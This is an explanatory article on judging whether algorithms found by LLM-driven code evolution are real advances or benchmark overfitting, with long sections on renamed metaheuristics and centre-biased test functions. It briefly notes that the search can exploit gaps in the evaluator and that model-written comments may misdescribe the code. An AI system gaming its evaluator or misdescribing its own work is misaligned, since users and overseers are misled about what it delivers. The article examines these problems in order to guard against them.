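# Judging whether AI-discovered algorithms are real advances or products of benchmark overfitting

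## What AI-discovered algorithms are and how they are judged

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a class of problems, such as sorting a list or finding a short delivery route. People have written nearly all algorithms by hand, although for decades researchers in genetic programming have also bred small programs by random variation and selection. Since 2023, researchers have used large language models, which are neural networks trained on text and code, to vary the programs instead, a method they call code evolution. The model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores the result, and the model receives the better programs to change further. After thousands or millions of rounds, a person examines the best program.

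Three systems will serve as examples. Google DeepMind's FunSearch evolves a single function of ten or twenty lines (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023, *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*). Its successor, AlphaEvolve, evolves whole files of up to several hundred lines (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). LLaMEA, which van Stein and Bäck built at Leiden University, writes general-purpose optimisation methods (*LLaMEA*, 2024).

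By 2026 such systems were in use outside the laboratory. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists uses in chip design, database storage, DNA sequencing, quantum circuits and delivery routing, and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes using it to speed up computation on encrypted data. In July 2026 Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers, and early users included the chemical company BASF and the software firms JetBrains and Kinaxis. In most of these cases, the evidence that a new algorithm is good is its score on a test. The value of that score as evidence depends on what the test contained and who had used it before.

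### The vocabulary of benchmarking

Most of the terms are easiest to explain with bin packing, the problem of fitting items of various sizes into as few fixed-size bins as possible. Finding the minimum for a long list of items can take impractically long, so people use a *heuristic*, a rule that finds good solutions quickly but doesn't guarantee the best one. One heuristic, called best fit, puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room for it. A *metaheuristic* is a general search strategy that can be applied to many optimisation problems. For example, an evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of trial solutions, such as packings or aircraft wing shapes, varies them and drops the worse ones.

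An *instance* is one problem to solve, such as a particular list of 500 items. A *benchmark suite* is a fixed collection of instances or test functions on which researchers compare algorithms. Van Stein and Bäck used BBOB, a well-known suite of 24 mathematical functions. The algorithm has to find the lowest point of each function by sampling values, and randomly transforming a function produces its different instances. The *baseline* is the existing or simpler method that a new algorithm has to beat. Best fit is an obvious baseline for a new packing rule.

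*Held-out instances* are instances that played no part in producing or selecting the algorithm. When Novikov and colleagues evolved a rule for splitting large matrix multiplications into pieces, they ran the search on half of the matrix shapes they had collected and kept the other half for testing. An instance stops being held out once someone uses it to choose between finished candidates, even if the search never used it.

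*Benchmark overfitting* is a gain that appears on the instances used for development and shrinks or vanishes on others. For example, if the training lists for a packing rule happen to contain no small items, the search may settle on a rule that relies on their absence and wastes space when they appear.

### The code-evolution loop

FunSearch's work on the cap set problem shows the loop in its plainest form. The problem concerns a grid with *n* dimensions and three positions along each, and asks for the largest set of grid points of which no three lie on a line (lines wrap around the edges). Romera-Paredes and colleagues supplied an evaluator, which is the program that runs a candidate and returns its score. They also supplied a skeleton that starts from an empty set and keeps adding the point of highest priority that does not break the rule. The function that assigns the priorities began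 as a constant, and it was the only part the search could change. One round then goes like this:

1. The system draws two earlier versions of the priority function from a database and puts them into a prompt, the lower-scoring one labelled version 0 and the higher-scoring one version 1. Below them stands the heading of a version 2 with nothing under it.
2. The language model writes the missing function, which is the new candidate program. Since the versions rise in score, a natural continuation is a function that is better still.
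3. The evaluator runs the skeleton with the candidate inside it. It throws out programs that crash, exceed the limits on time or memory, or return an invalid set.
4. Each surviving program receives a score, here the number of points in its set. Where a program has to handle several inputs, the evaluator combines the results, for instance into a mean.
5. The program enters the database with its score, and selection begins. FunSearch groups programs that have identical results and draws group *i* with a probability proportional to $\exp(s_i/T)$, where $s_i$ is the group's score and $T$ a parameter that controls how strongly the draw favours the leaders. Within a group it prefers shorter programs.
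6. The next prompt draws on the enlarged database.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues had the model write roughly a million programs. They divided the programs into separate "islands" to keep the search from settling on one mediocre idea. Every four hours, the system emptied the worse half of the islands and restarted each with the best program from one of the surviving islands.

AlphaEvolve and LLaMEA vary this scheme. In AlphaEvolve, the model usually returns edits, each giving a passage to find and its replacement, and the prompt can include test results, instructions and relevant papers. With stronger models and richer prompts, AlphaEvolve needs thousands of programs where FunSearch needed millions. LLaMEA has no population. Each prompt contains the task, the names and scores of all earlier attempts, the full code of either the best or the latest one, and a request to "either refine or redesign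 to improve the algorithm". The evaluator runs the new algorithm on the 24 BBOB functions and returns an average score, which is better the sooner the algorithm reaches low values. Each LLaMEA run lasts 100 rounds.

In all three systems, a person designs the evaluator whose scores guide the search. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025), in *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, ask customers for a problem specification, a working seed program and the evaluation code, and the system does the rest. The customer's part can be the larger one. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes subject experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The search can also exploit any gap between what the evaluator measures and what its designer wanted, and it is likely to find such a gap over a million attempts.

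### Checkable objects and algorithms for future inputs

Code evolution yields two very different kinds of product, and most disputes in this field are easier to understand when the two are distinguished.

One example is the task of placing 26 circles of any sizes in a square with sides of length 1 so that no two overlap and the sum of their radii is as large as possible. An answer consists of 78 numbers: two coordinates and a radius for each circle. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) point out in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* that improving the record only means finding a list of numbers with the right properties. *Escher-Loop* (2026) describes a short evaluator for the task. It checks that every circle lies inside the square, so that $r_i \le x_i \le 1-r_i$ and likewise for $y_i$, and that the centres of any two circles are at least $r_i + r_j$ apart. The score is $\sum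 r_i$.

*A Power-Diagram Upper Bound for Twenty-Six Variable-Radius Disks in a Square* (Agarwal, 2026) does this check without rounding. It takes a packing written to 50 decimal places, treats each number as an exact fraction, and uses integer arithmetic to verify 104 inequalities for whether the circles stay inside the square and 325 for whether any two overlap. The radii add up to 2.635983, which matches the best packing in Packomania, a public table of records.

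A packing like this is a checkable object because its value can be verified directly and does not depend on future inputs. Once the 429 inequalities hold, the result is valid regardless of how many programs failed during the search or how closely somebody tuned the search to this one problem. For example, FunSearch found its record cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions in only four of 140 runs, but this does not affect the set's validity. Overfitting is not a danger, because the instance used for development is the one people wanted to solve. The check does not establish whether a better object exists. Agarwal proves that no packing of 26 circles can exceed 2.7169, about 3% above the record, so there may still be room for improvement.

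A rule for assigning jobs to the computers in a data centre is in a different position, because it will have to deal with jobs that nobody has submitted yet. Write $s(A,x)$ for the score of algorithm $A$ on instance $x$, and $D$ for the distribution from which future instances will come. What the owner of the data centre cares about is the expected score

$$V(A) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\,s(A,x)\,],$$

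and what a benchmark delivers is the average $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(A,x_i)$ over *n* instances that happen to be available. The average is a fair estimate of $V(A)$ under two conditions: the instances come from $D$, and nobody used them to produce or choose $A$. Code evolution violates the second condition by design, since it keeps $A$ precisely because $A$'s average on those instances is high. Held-out instances repair that. The first condition is harder to meet, because $D$ lies in the future and may drift. Novikov and colleagues, who evolved such a scheduling rule on historical records of Google's workloads, tested it on recent workloads it had not met and then measured it again in live operation, where the jobs really do come from $D$.

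A single run can produce both a mathematical construction and a program that searches for one, and it is easy to credit one with the strengths of the other. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) mostly ran AlphaEvolve in what they call search mode. Each evolved program gets the best construction so far and a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve it, and is scored on the best construction it finds. The final construction is often the work of several programs, with early ones making large gains from a poor start and later ones making small refinements. That construction keeps its value permanently, but the last program may be useless on any other problem, and perhaps even on the same problem from a different starting point.

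In their "generalizer mode", Georgiev and colleagues asked for a program that works for every problem size and scored it on many sizes. Good scores on those sizes leave some doubt about the rest. In mathematics, a proof can remove that doubt, which usually isn't possible in engineering. For one such construction, the AI system Deep Think found a proof of correctness and an exact formula for the size of the sets, and a second system, AlphaProof, put the proof into a form that a computer can check. The proof covers inputs on which the program had never been tested.

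### Four claims behind one score

Suppose that an evolved program has the best score anyone has recorded on some benchmark. Its makers might conclude any of the following:

1. They have a better solution to one particular problem.
2. They have a better specialist, an algorithm that is good on one narrow class of instances.
3. They have a better generalist, an algorithm that is good on many classes.
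4. They have a new idea that other people can reuse.

A program can satisfy the last claim without satisfying the first three, so each claim needs its own evidence.

To show that a solution to one problem improves on the previous best, it is enough to present the solution, check it exactly and compare it carefully with existing records. AlphaEvolve raised the record for packing 26 circles from 2.634 to 2.6358, and others have since gone slightly higher. One success was enough each time, because repeated runs would only provide information about the search method. A claim that the solution is the best possible also requires a proof that no better one exists.

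To show that an algorithm is better for a particular class of instances, researchers must name the class before testing, test on held-out members of it, and repeat the runs wherever chance affects the results. The algorithm doesn't have to work outside that class, just as Google's scheduling rule doesn't have to work on another company's machines. The weak point is often the baseline. A program tuned to a class of instances over thousands of trials will often beat an old method on its default settings, but this may show only that tuning helps. A fair comparison uses the old method tuned with equal care and given the same computing budget. Van Stein and Bäck included such a baseline, a version of the established metaheuristic CMA-ES that had performed best among more than 52,000 variants on the same benchmark. Their best evolved program beat ordinary CMA-ES but fell just short of the tuned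 version on their overall measure for five-dimensional problems.

To show that an algorithm is a better generalist, researchers have to test it on many classes of instances, including some that were not used in development and that differ in size, structure and origin. New instances from the same suite are not enough, because new transformations of 24 functions still test only those 24 functions. Van Stein and Bäck evolved their algorithms on problems with five variables and also tested them on problems with ten and twenty, which extends the claim to larger problems but not to other functions. Researchers should also report results for each class, because an average can hide specialization. An algorithm that gains 30 points on one class and loses 2 points on each of ten others still has a higher average over all eleven.

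The score matters least when the claim is that an algorithm contains a new idea. To check that claim, somebody has to read the code, isolate the mechanism, remove it to see whether performance drops (an *ablation*), and search the literature for earlier versions. Van Stein and Bäck's best program was named "ERADS QuantumFluxUltraRefined", but on inspection it looked much like standard differential evolution, a metaheuristic from the 1990s, though they found some details in it that they believe are new.

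The most convincing evidence is successful reuse, as in FunSearch. Romera-Paredes and colleagues were looking for admissible sets, which mathematicians use to build large cap sets in high dimensions. One evolved program produced a twelve-dimensional set that raised the lower bound on the growth rate of cap sets from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers read the code and noticed that the program treated the twelve coordinates as four groups of three, and that rotating the coordinates within a group left the set unchanged. They then restricted the search to sets with this kind of symmetry. The much smaller search space allowed them to go up to 24 dimensions and raise the bound to 2.2202. Roughly four fifths of the total gain came after a person had understood the program.

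Even a construction that scores worse than others can be useful if mathematicians build on it. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve's first promising attempt at Nikodym sets, another family of point sets over finite number systems, used surfaces so complicated that Deep Think had difficulty analysing them. The mathematicians replaced these by hand with simpler surfaces, added a probabilistic argument, and obtained a construction better than both AlphaEvolve's and the previous best known.

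## Old optimisation methods under new names

Researchers were already arguing about which new algorithms contained new ideas before AI began writing them. Since about 2000, specialists in metaheuristics have published hundreds of methods named after wolves, bats, whales, jazz musicians and drops of water, usually with better benchmark scores than older methods. Critics translated some of the most cited ones into ordinary mathematics and found little new. Reviewers can translate a program written by a language model in the same way to check whether its ideas are new.

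### How the metaphors multiplied

The early metaphors did bring new ideas. *Metaheuristics* (Sörensen, 2013) traces the fashion for such metaphors back to simulated annealing, a method from 1983. Annealing is the slow cooling of metal or glass, which lets the atoms settle into an orderly, low-energy structure. The algorithm makes random changes to a solution and keeps every improvement. It also accepts some changes for the worse, less and less often as a "temperature" parameter falls, so the search can leave a mediocre solution whose neighbours are all worse. This idea was new, and it can be explained without the metaphor. Genetic algorithms and ant colony optimisation also added ideas that other researchers could use.

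In 1997 Fred Glover, who had coined the word "metaheuristic", joked in a book that it was surprising nobody had yet based an optimisation method on bees. Three bee algorithms appeared between 2004 and 2006. Later methods were based on flies, termites, fireflies, glow worms and "intelligent" water drops flowing to the sea.

Campelo and Aranha have kept a satirical catalogue of such methods since 2014, and they draw on it in *Lessons from the Evolutionary Computation Bestiary*. It lists a few new methods a year up to 2008, more than one a month from 2009 to 2013, and about two a month after that, including ones based on zombies, reincarnation and three kinds of football. The six authors who appear most often in the catalogue each created between six and ten methods. By 2026 the total had passed 500, according to *Beyond metaphors* by Camacho-Villalón, Stützle and Dorigo.

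The new vocabularies make it hard to see that two methods do the same thing. One paper describes a bird throwing a cuckoo's egg out of its nest, and another describes a scout bee leaving the hive. Campelo and Aranha point out that both descriptions mean generating a new random solution when the search has stalled.

Harmony search, which Geem and colleagues introduced in 2001, takes its vocabulary from jazz. In Sörensen's translation, a "harmony" is a solution, a "note" is the value of one variable, and the "harmony memory" is the set of solutions currently kept. In each round, the algorithm makes one new solution. For each variable, it either copies the value from a solution in the set, sometimes with a small change, or draws a value at random. If the new solution is better than the worst one in the set, it replaces that solution.

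Readers who knew the older literature could recognise this as an evolution strategy, a kind of evolutionary algorithm that Ingo Rechenberg developed in the early 1970s. The form called (μ+1) keeps μ solutions, combines and mutates them to make one more, and drops the worst of the μ+1. Dennis Weyland made the comparison in 2010. Weyland (2015), in *A critical analysis of the harmony search algorithm*, then proved formally that harmony search is a special case of evolution strategies. The proof also limits what harmony search can achieve. If $H$ is the set of all harmony search algorithms and $E$ the set of all evolution strategies, then $H \subseteq E$, and so

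$$\max_{A \in H} V(A) \;\le\; \max_{A \in E} V(A),$$

where $V(A)$ is again the expected score on future instances. A well-tuned harmony search can still beat a badly tuned evolution strategy, but the best harmony search cannot beat the best evolution strategy.

### Taking the grey wolf apart

Weyland's proof is an example of component-based analysis, a more general procedure. The analyst first removes the metaphor and writes the algorithm in standard notation, paying most attention to the update rule, the formula that turns current solutions into new ones. The analyst then splits the rule into parts and looks for each part in earlier algorithms. Camacho-Villalón, Dorigo and Stützle (2022) did this for six methods in *Exposing the grey wolf, moth-flame, whale, firefly, bat, and antlion algorithms*. They considered the metaphor only at the end, when they asked whether it had supplied any useful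 ideas and any new ones.

The grey wolf optimiser dates from 2014 and had 8,468 citations by June 2022. Its inventors describe a pack in which alpha, beta and delta wolves lead the hunt and the omega wolves follow. In plain terms, the three leaders are the three best solutions of the current round, here $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$. Every solution $x_i$ then moves according to

$$s_k = g_k - a_t\,(2r_k - 1)\odot\left|\,2q_k \odot g_k - x_i\,\right| \quad (k = 1,2,3), \qquad x_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{s_1+s_2+s_3}{3}.$$

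Here $r_k$ and $q_k$ are lists of random numbers between 0 and 1, $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and the bars take the absolute value of each entry. The parameter $a_t$ falls steadily from 2 to 0 during the run.

Substituting the first formula into the second makes the rule easier to read:

$$x_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{g_1+g_2+g_3}{3} \;-\; \frac{a_t}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3}(2r_k-1)\odot\left|\,2q_k\odot g_k - x_i\,\right|.$$

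The entries of $2r_k-1$ are as likely to be negative as positive, so the second term averages to zero. Every solution therefore moves to the average of the three leaders, plus random noise that shrinks to zero by the end of the run. If the leaders are at 4, 5 and 9 on a line, every solution moves to 6 plus noise.

The older method is particle swarm optimisation, which Kennedy and Eberhart published in 1995 with flocks of birds in mind. Each solution, or particle, has a position $x_i$ and a velocity $v_i$. It keeps a record of the best position it has visited, $p_i$, and of the best that any of its neighbours has visited, $l_i$. The standard rule is

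$$v_i^{\text{new}} = \omega v_i + c_1 u\odot(p_i-x_i) + c_2 w\odot(l_i-x_i), \qquad x_i^{\text{new}} = x_i + v_i^{\text{new}},$$

with random lists $u$ and $w$ and fixed weights $\omega$, $c_1$ and $c_2$. The particle keeps some of its old motion and drifts towards the two good positions. A 2011 version of the method first computes two helper points and an average:

$$P_i = x_i + c_1 u\odot(p_i-x_i), \qquad L_i = x_i + c_2 w\odot(l_i-x_i), \qquad m_i = \frac{x_i+P_i+L_i}{3}.$$

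It then picks a random point in the ball centred at $m_i$ with $x_i$ on its surface, adds $\omega v_i$, and moves the particle there.

Camacho-Villalón and colleagues show that the grey wolf optimiser and the 2011 particle swarm both build three points from good positions already found and take their average. In the swarm, each particle builds the points from its own position and records, whereas in the grey wolf optimiser all solutions use the same three leaders. The swarm then draws a random point around the average, while the grey wolf optimiser moves to the average itself. Moving to the average also has a precedent in the "simple dynamic" swarms that Peña described in 2008, which use the rule $x_i^{\text{new}} = x_i + \varepsilon(y - x_i)$, where $y$ is a weighted average of selected particles. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and three equally weighted particles, this rule becomes the averaging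 step of the grey wolf optimiser.

That leaves the noise term. The first version of the algorithm lacked the factor $a_t(2r_k-1)$, and the inventors found that it tended to get stuck because all solutions crowded around the same three leaders. They added the factor to fix this. In particle swarms, velocities and personal records already keep the particles apart. The inventors explained the added noise as wolves spreading out to search for other prey, which was not among the phases of the hunt they had described. Thus the version closest to the wolves performed poorly, and the inventors repaired it with an ordinary method, also used in simulated annealing, of starting with a lot of randomness and gradually reducing it.

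### The other five algorithms

Four of the remaining algorithms were also variants of particle swarm optimisation, and the antlion optimiser was a variant of evolution strategies. Together, the six algorithms had almost 28,000 citations in June 2022.

| Algorithm | Earlier methods with the same parts | Main remaining difference |
|---|---|---|
| Grey wolf (2014) | 2011 standard particle swarm, simple dynamic swarms | All solutions follow the same three leaders |
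| Moth-flame (2015) | Extrapolation particle swarm, rank-based selection | Each solution follows the leader that matches its own rank |
| Whale (2016) | The same particle swarms as for grey wolf and moth-flame | Chance decides which of three update rules applies |
| Firefly (2009) | Simple dynamic, extrapolation and fully informed particle swarms | The pull depends on distance instead of difference in quality |
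| Bat (2010) | Standard particle swarm, simulated annealing | The acceptance probability falls only after an acceptance |
| Antlion (2015) | (μ+λ) evolution strategy | Mutation comes before recombination |

The antlion optimiser is the clearest case of a complicated description for a simple operation. To imitate an ant wandering over sand, it takes a long series of random steps of +1 or −1 for every variable of every solution, then rescales the result. The sum of many such steps approximately follows the normal distribution, or bell curve. Evolution strategies have always drawn a number directly from that distribution, with the same effect and much less computing. The whale algorithm models the spiral of bubbles that humpback whales blow around their prey with the same formula that Seyedali Mirjalili, who worked on both algorithms, had used a year earlier for moths spiralling around a lamp.

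Some of these matches are closer than others. Setting $\omega = 1$ and $c_1 = 0$ in the standard particle swarm gives almost exactly the bat algorithm's velocity rule. The moth-flame algorithm's rule matches less closely. It has the same form as the extrapolation swarm's rule, but it takes the absolute value of a difference where the older rule keeps the sign, and it multiplies the result by a random cosine. So the claim that an algorithm "is" particle swarm optimisation may mean only that each of its parts closely resembles something in the earlier literature. This resemblance is good evidence against a claim to a new idea, but unlike Weyland's proof, it doesn't limit how well the algorithm can perform. A small change to a formula can sometimes affect performance a great deal, and only an experiment can show whether it does.

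### What the defenders say

Critics of metaphors agree with defenders that simulated annealing and ant colony optimisation show nature can be a good source of ideas. Dorigo, one of the most persistent critics, invented ant colony optimisation. The critics object to using the source of an idea as evidence for its quality. Campelo and Aranha give the example of the chemist August Kekulé, who said he got the idea for benzene's ring structure from a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. He mentioned the daydream 25 years after proposing the structure, and chemists have never used the snake metaphor to discuss benzene.

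An algorithm based on a careful metaphor can still turn out to be closely related to a known method. In 2008, Dan Simon introduced biogeography-based optimisation, which is modelled on the way species spread between islands. Three years later, he and colleagues showed that it generalised a genetic algorithm from the 1960s.

Geem replied to Weyland's 2010 paper. According to Sörensen, one of Geem's arguments was that Wikipedia did not mention a (μ+1) evolution strategy, but that is poor evidence about a method from 1973. Geem also argued that evolution strategies were made for continuous variables and harmony search for discrete ones, and that evolution strategies select two parents for each new solution while harmony search selects none. The first difference is in the problems people applied the methods to, and the same rules for combining and replacing solutions can work for both kinds of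 variable. The second is weak because evolution strategies can combine more than two parents, and copying each variable from any solution in the set, as harmony search does, is one way to do that. Geem's better argument was that an algorithm deserves to survive if it performs well, whether or not it is new.

This makes the measured results decisive, and there are many of them. Some can be checked in Geem's own field, the design of water distribution networks. De Corte and Sörensen reviewed the metaheuristics that researchers had applied there, including genetic algorithms, leaping frogs and a hybrid of particle swarm and harmony search. All had performed excellently, but on only three or four very small instances, which were too easy to separate a good method from a mediocre one. The most complicated method took almost seven pages to explain, yet none outperformed a simple heuristic that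 builds the network step by step and can be explained in one paragraph.

Campelo and Aranha describe similar weaknesses across the literature. Researchers tune their own method carefully but leave competing methods on default settings. They choose other metaphor-based methods as baselines, sometimes only ones based on the same group of animals, and don't check whether the results hold on independent instances. Some benchmarks also reward centre bias, a built-in pull towards the middle of the search range. Tests like these can make relabelled methods appear to keep improving on each other. Oskay's *When Optimization Meets Clickbait* makes this point about harmony search, which researchers reported as successful even though it could never outperform the best evolution strategy.

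The No Free Lunch theorems do not justify continuing to invent new algorithms, as a later section explains, though some authors cite them as a further defence of the practice.

### Rules for journals

In 2010, a Google Scholar search for "harmony search" returned a little over 500 results. Sörensen repeated the search two years after Weyland's critique and found almost 3,000. Since published criticism had so little effect, critics turned to the journals.

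The Journal of Heuristics' *Policies on Heuristic Search* states, "Renaming existing concepts does not count as a contribution." Authors may take inspiration from anything, but they must describe their method without metaphor, break it into components, measure each one's contribution and relate the method to earlier procedures. They must also tune parameters on one set of instances and test on another. Under the policy, reporting that one procedure beat another has no value without some insight into why. *Swarm Intelligence*, *Evolutionary Computation*, *4OR* and an ACM journal on evolutionary learning also adopted rules on metaphors.

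In 2022, eight researchers, among them Sörensen, Dorigo, Campelo and Aranha, published an open letter asking all editors in the field to do the same. More than 90 people signed it. The letter proposed four conditions for publishing a metaphor-based method: standard terminology, a useful new concept, a scientific reason for the metaphor, and a fair comparison with the best existing methods.

In August 2016 the *Journal of Heuristics* published an article on a method called "Flying Elephants", contrary to its own policy. Laguna (2016), in *Editor's Note on the MIC 2013 Special Issue*, explained that the issue's guest editors had not known about the policy, but judged the content to be solid. The method generalised an earlier technique called hyperbolic smoothing and performed well on five classes of problems, and the journal would probably have accepted it under a different name. A silly name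 is therefore a reason to look closely at a method, but the verdict has to rest on an analysis of its components.

The rules seem to have done little to slow the publication of metaphor-based algorithms. Camacho-Villalón and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the critics' efforts had had "a limited impact" and that the number of these algorithms had kept growing after the open letter. The rules may still have worked at the journals that adopted them, since nobody knows how many papers those journals turned away and authors could publish elsewhere. In the Bestiary's data up to 2020, most of the journals that had introduced several such methods were in engineering and other applied fields, where reviewers may not know the older algorithms. One biomedical journal published a "COVID-19 optimisation algorithm" that did not address any medical question.

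Campelo and Aranha say authors also continued because they were under pressure to publish and collect citations. They mention that inventors of new methods often write to ask for a place in the Bestiary, despite its mocking tone.

### From metaphors to automated design

*Beyond metaphors* recommends designing metaheuristics automatically instead of by hand. According to Camacho-Villalón and colleagues, manual design is slow and error-prone, and leaves a poor record of why the designer made each choice. Automatic design treats the making of an algorithm as an optimisation problem. A software library supplies components, such as ways to select, combine and mutate solutions. A template determines how these may fit together, and a configuration tool tries many combinations on sample instances. The three researchers have built such a library themselves, so they are recommending their own line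 of work.

Every part of an algorithm assembled in this way has a standard name in the library, so a reader can see which known methods it combines without a separate component-based analysis. The algorithm could still overfit the sample instances, but it would be hard to pass off as a new method inspired by wolves.

The comment also welcomes algorithms written by language models, citing LLaMEA as a system whose algorithms "outperform state-of-the-art baselines". This slightly overstates the result, because LLaMEA's best program narrowly lost to the tuned CMA-ES. Unlike the other kind of automation, which chooses from a list of labelled parts, a language model writes free-form code. It often supplies the name and explanation as well, so the vocabulary can again hide what the algorithm does.

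In *Leveraging Large Language Model to Generate a Novel Metaheuristic Algorithm*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2024) used ChatGPT-3.5 to design "zoological search optimization", an animal-inspired method with one operator based on predators and prey and another based on flocking. They tested it and four variants on two standard collections of functions and six engineering problems. A good score on such tests would not show whether either operator differs from those of particle swarm optimisation, which was itself inspired by flocking. LLaMEA's "ERADS QuantumFluxUltraRefined", which resembles differential evolution, is a similar case.

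### Component analysis of machine-written code

Suppose that a language model returns an optimiser with a function called `quantum_tunnel`, and a comment saying that it carries solutions through barriers in the search space. The analyst ignores the comment, gives the variables neutral names and writes down what the function computes:

$$x^{\text{new}} = x_a + F\,(x_b - x_c),$$

where $x_a$, $x_b$ and $x_c$ are three randomly chosen solutions and $F$ is a constant. This is the mutation step of differential evolution. The analyst then does the same for the rest of the program: how it chooses starting points, which solutions it keeps, how its parameters change over time, and when it restarts. Code that never runs, or whose result the program never uses, drops out at this stage.

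An AI-discovered algorithm is in one respect easier to check than the grey wolf optimiser was, because the analyst has the program and doesn't need to reconstruct it from a paper, where text, equations and software may disagree. A suspected match is also easy to test. The analyst can set the known method's parameters to the values that should make the two equivalent, give both programs the same random numbers, and compare the solutions they visit. If the solutions differ, the first difference can be traced to the line of code responsible. An ablation can then show whether that line improves the score on held-out instances. If it does, and a literature search finds no precedent, the analyst has a candidate for a new idea, though it may be only a small part of the program.

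Researchers can also compare programs by how they search. *Behaviour Space Analysis of LLM-driven Meta-heuristic Discovery* (van Stein, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested six versions of LLaMEA, which differed in how the prompt asked for changes, on ten functions from the BBOB suite. The study recorded the resulting optimisers' search paths and measured features of their code. The better optimisers concentrated more heavily on promising regions, converged faster and stalled less often. This helps to explain why some programs score higher, but it doesn't show whether they are new, because both old and new methods can search this way. Comparing behaviour is more useful for sorting many programs into groups, so that a person can analyse one or two from each.

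Readable code makes all of this possible, but people may also skip it because the code is readable. (The section on bin packing discusses how readable evolved programs really are.) A reader who can follow every line, and finds a fluent explanation beside it, may feel that they understand the method. But the explanation usually comes from the same model as the code, and the evaluator scores only the program's results, not whether the comments correctly describe how it gets them. The grey wolf optimiser also came with a fluent explanation, based on hunting, and formulas that readers could follow, but neither showed that the method was new.

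A clear explanation of an algorithm also doesn't show whether it is new. Language models are trained on a literature that contains both the classic methods and hundreds of renamed ones, so they are likely to produce a familiar mechanism under an unfamiliar name even when nobody intends to mislead.

Old methods under new names are harder to catch when AI generates the code, because there is so much more of it. Nine years passed between the first paper on harmony search and Weyland's critique, and Camacho-Villalón and colleagues considered it very challenging to examine all the metaphor-based algorithms that people had written by hand. A single LLaMEA run produces a hundred programs. Critics cannot keep up by analysing them one at a time, so the *Journal of Heuristics* has a more workable policy. It requires anyone who claims that an algorithm is new to supply the breakdown into components,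 the ablations and the search for precedents with the claim.

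## Test functions that favour flawed optimisers

Many optimisers named after animals achieved excellent scores on well-known test functions, and some of those scores depended on where each function's lowest point was. Each variable in these functions has a range, such as −100 to 100, and in many classic functions the lowest point is exactly in the middle, where every variable is zero. An optimiser with centre bias moves towards the middle whatever the problem, so it appears to solve these functions. According to *A Prescription of Methodological Guidelines for Comparing Bio-inspired Optimization Algorithms* (2020), many authors also assemble their own test sets, usually from well-known functions of this kind, which makes it easy for a new method's bias to match its tests.

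### How centre bias works

Take the sum of squares in 30 variables,

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{30} x_i^2, \qquad -100 \le x_i \le 100,$$

which has its minimum of zero at the centre. Now take an "optimiser" that halves every coordinate at each step and never looks at the value of $f$. If it starts in the corner where every coordinate is −100, the value starts at 300,000 and falls by a factor of four per step. After 23 steps it is below $10^{-8}$, which for practical purposes is a perfect solution.

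If we move the minimum to the point where every coordinate is 60, the function becomes $f(x) = \sum (x_i - 60)^2$. It has the same shape as before and is no harder for a sound method. The halving rule now starts at 768,000 and falls towards $30 \times 60^2 = 108{,}000$, the value at the centre, but never goes below it, however many steps it takes.

Published optimisers don't halve their coordinates so openly, but the grey wolf formula from the previous section has a similar effect. Suppose that the three leaders and all the other solutions have gathered at one point $g$. The update rule then becomes

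$$x^{\text{new}} = g - \frac{a_t}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3}(2r_k-1)\odot|2q_k-1|\odot|g|,$$

so the noise in each coordinate is at most $a_t$ times that coordinate's distance from zero. Near zero the noise is tiny, and it gets smaller each time a solution lands closer, which lets the search reach zero with great precision. If the solutions gather at 60 instead, the noise can be as large as $60a_t$, and it shrinks only because $a_t$ slowly falls during the run. The formula contains no instruction to go to the middle, and a reader could easily miss the bias.

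### Kůdela's tests

In 2022 Jakub Kůdela, an optimisation researcher at Brno University of Technology, wrote in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that centre bias was a problem across the whole field. The university reported that Kůdela had found it in seven methods over three years and knew of two earlier cases in which someone had noticed a discrepancy in a single publication. The older test sets had hidden the fault because a score doesn't show how the algorithm reached it.

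A larger survey, *The Evolutionary Computation Methods No One Should Use* (Kůdela, 2023), later tested 90 methods published between 1987 and 2022 on 13 classic functions with 30 variables. Each method had 20 runs per function and could try up to 50,000 points per run. Kůdela recorded the average error (the gap between the best value found and the true minimum) and counted anything below $10^{-8}$ as $10^{-8}$. He then shifted every function by 10% of its range (20 units on a range from −100 to 100) and repeated the runs.

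A sound method should do about equally well both times. For each function Kůdela divided the error after the shift by the error before it, and he combined the 13 ratios into a geometric mean:

$$R = \left(\prod_{j=1}^{13} \frac{\text{error on shifted function } j}{\text{error on original function } j}\right)^{1/13}.$$

He called a method centre-biased if $R$ was above 10, and 47 of the 90 methods were. Differential evolution and particle swarm optimisation both scored 0.97. The grey wolf optimiser scored about 889,000, and the "arithmetic optimization algorithm" of 2021 scored ten billion. The oldest of the 47 dates from 2012, and a large majority of the newest methods were biased.

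Some of the raw errors show how this affects a comparison between L-SHADE, a 2014 refinement of differential evolution, and the Runge Kutta optimiser, a centre-biased method from 2021.

| Function | L-SHADE, original | L-SHADE, shifted | Runge Kutta, original | Runge Kutta, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rastrigin | 10.8 | 11.0 | 10⁻⁸ | 29.9 |
| Ackley | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ | 2.86 |
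| Schwefel 2.21 | 0.0051 | 0.0038 | 10⁻⁸ | 2.54 |
| Schwefel 2.26 | 164 | 180 | 4,190 | 4,900 |

The Runge Kutta optimiser beat L-SHADE on six of the 13 original functions, tied on four and lost on three. After the shift, it lost on all 13. Schwefel 2.26 is the only function in the set whose minimum lies far from the centre, and the Runge Kutta optimiser did much worse than L-SHADE on it even before the shift.

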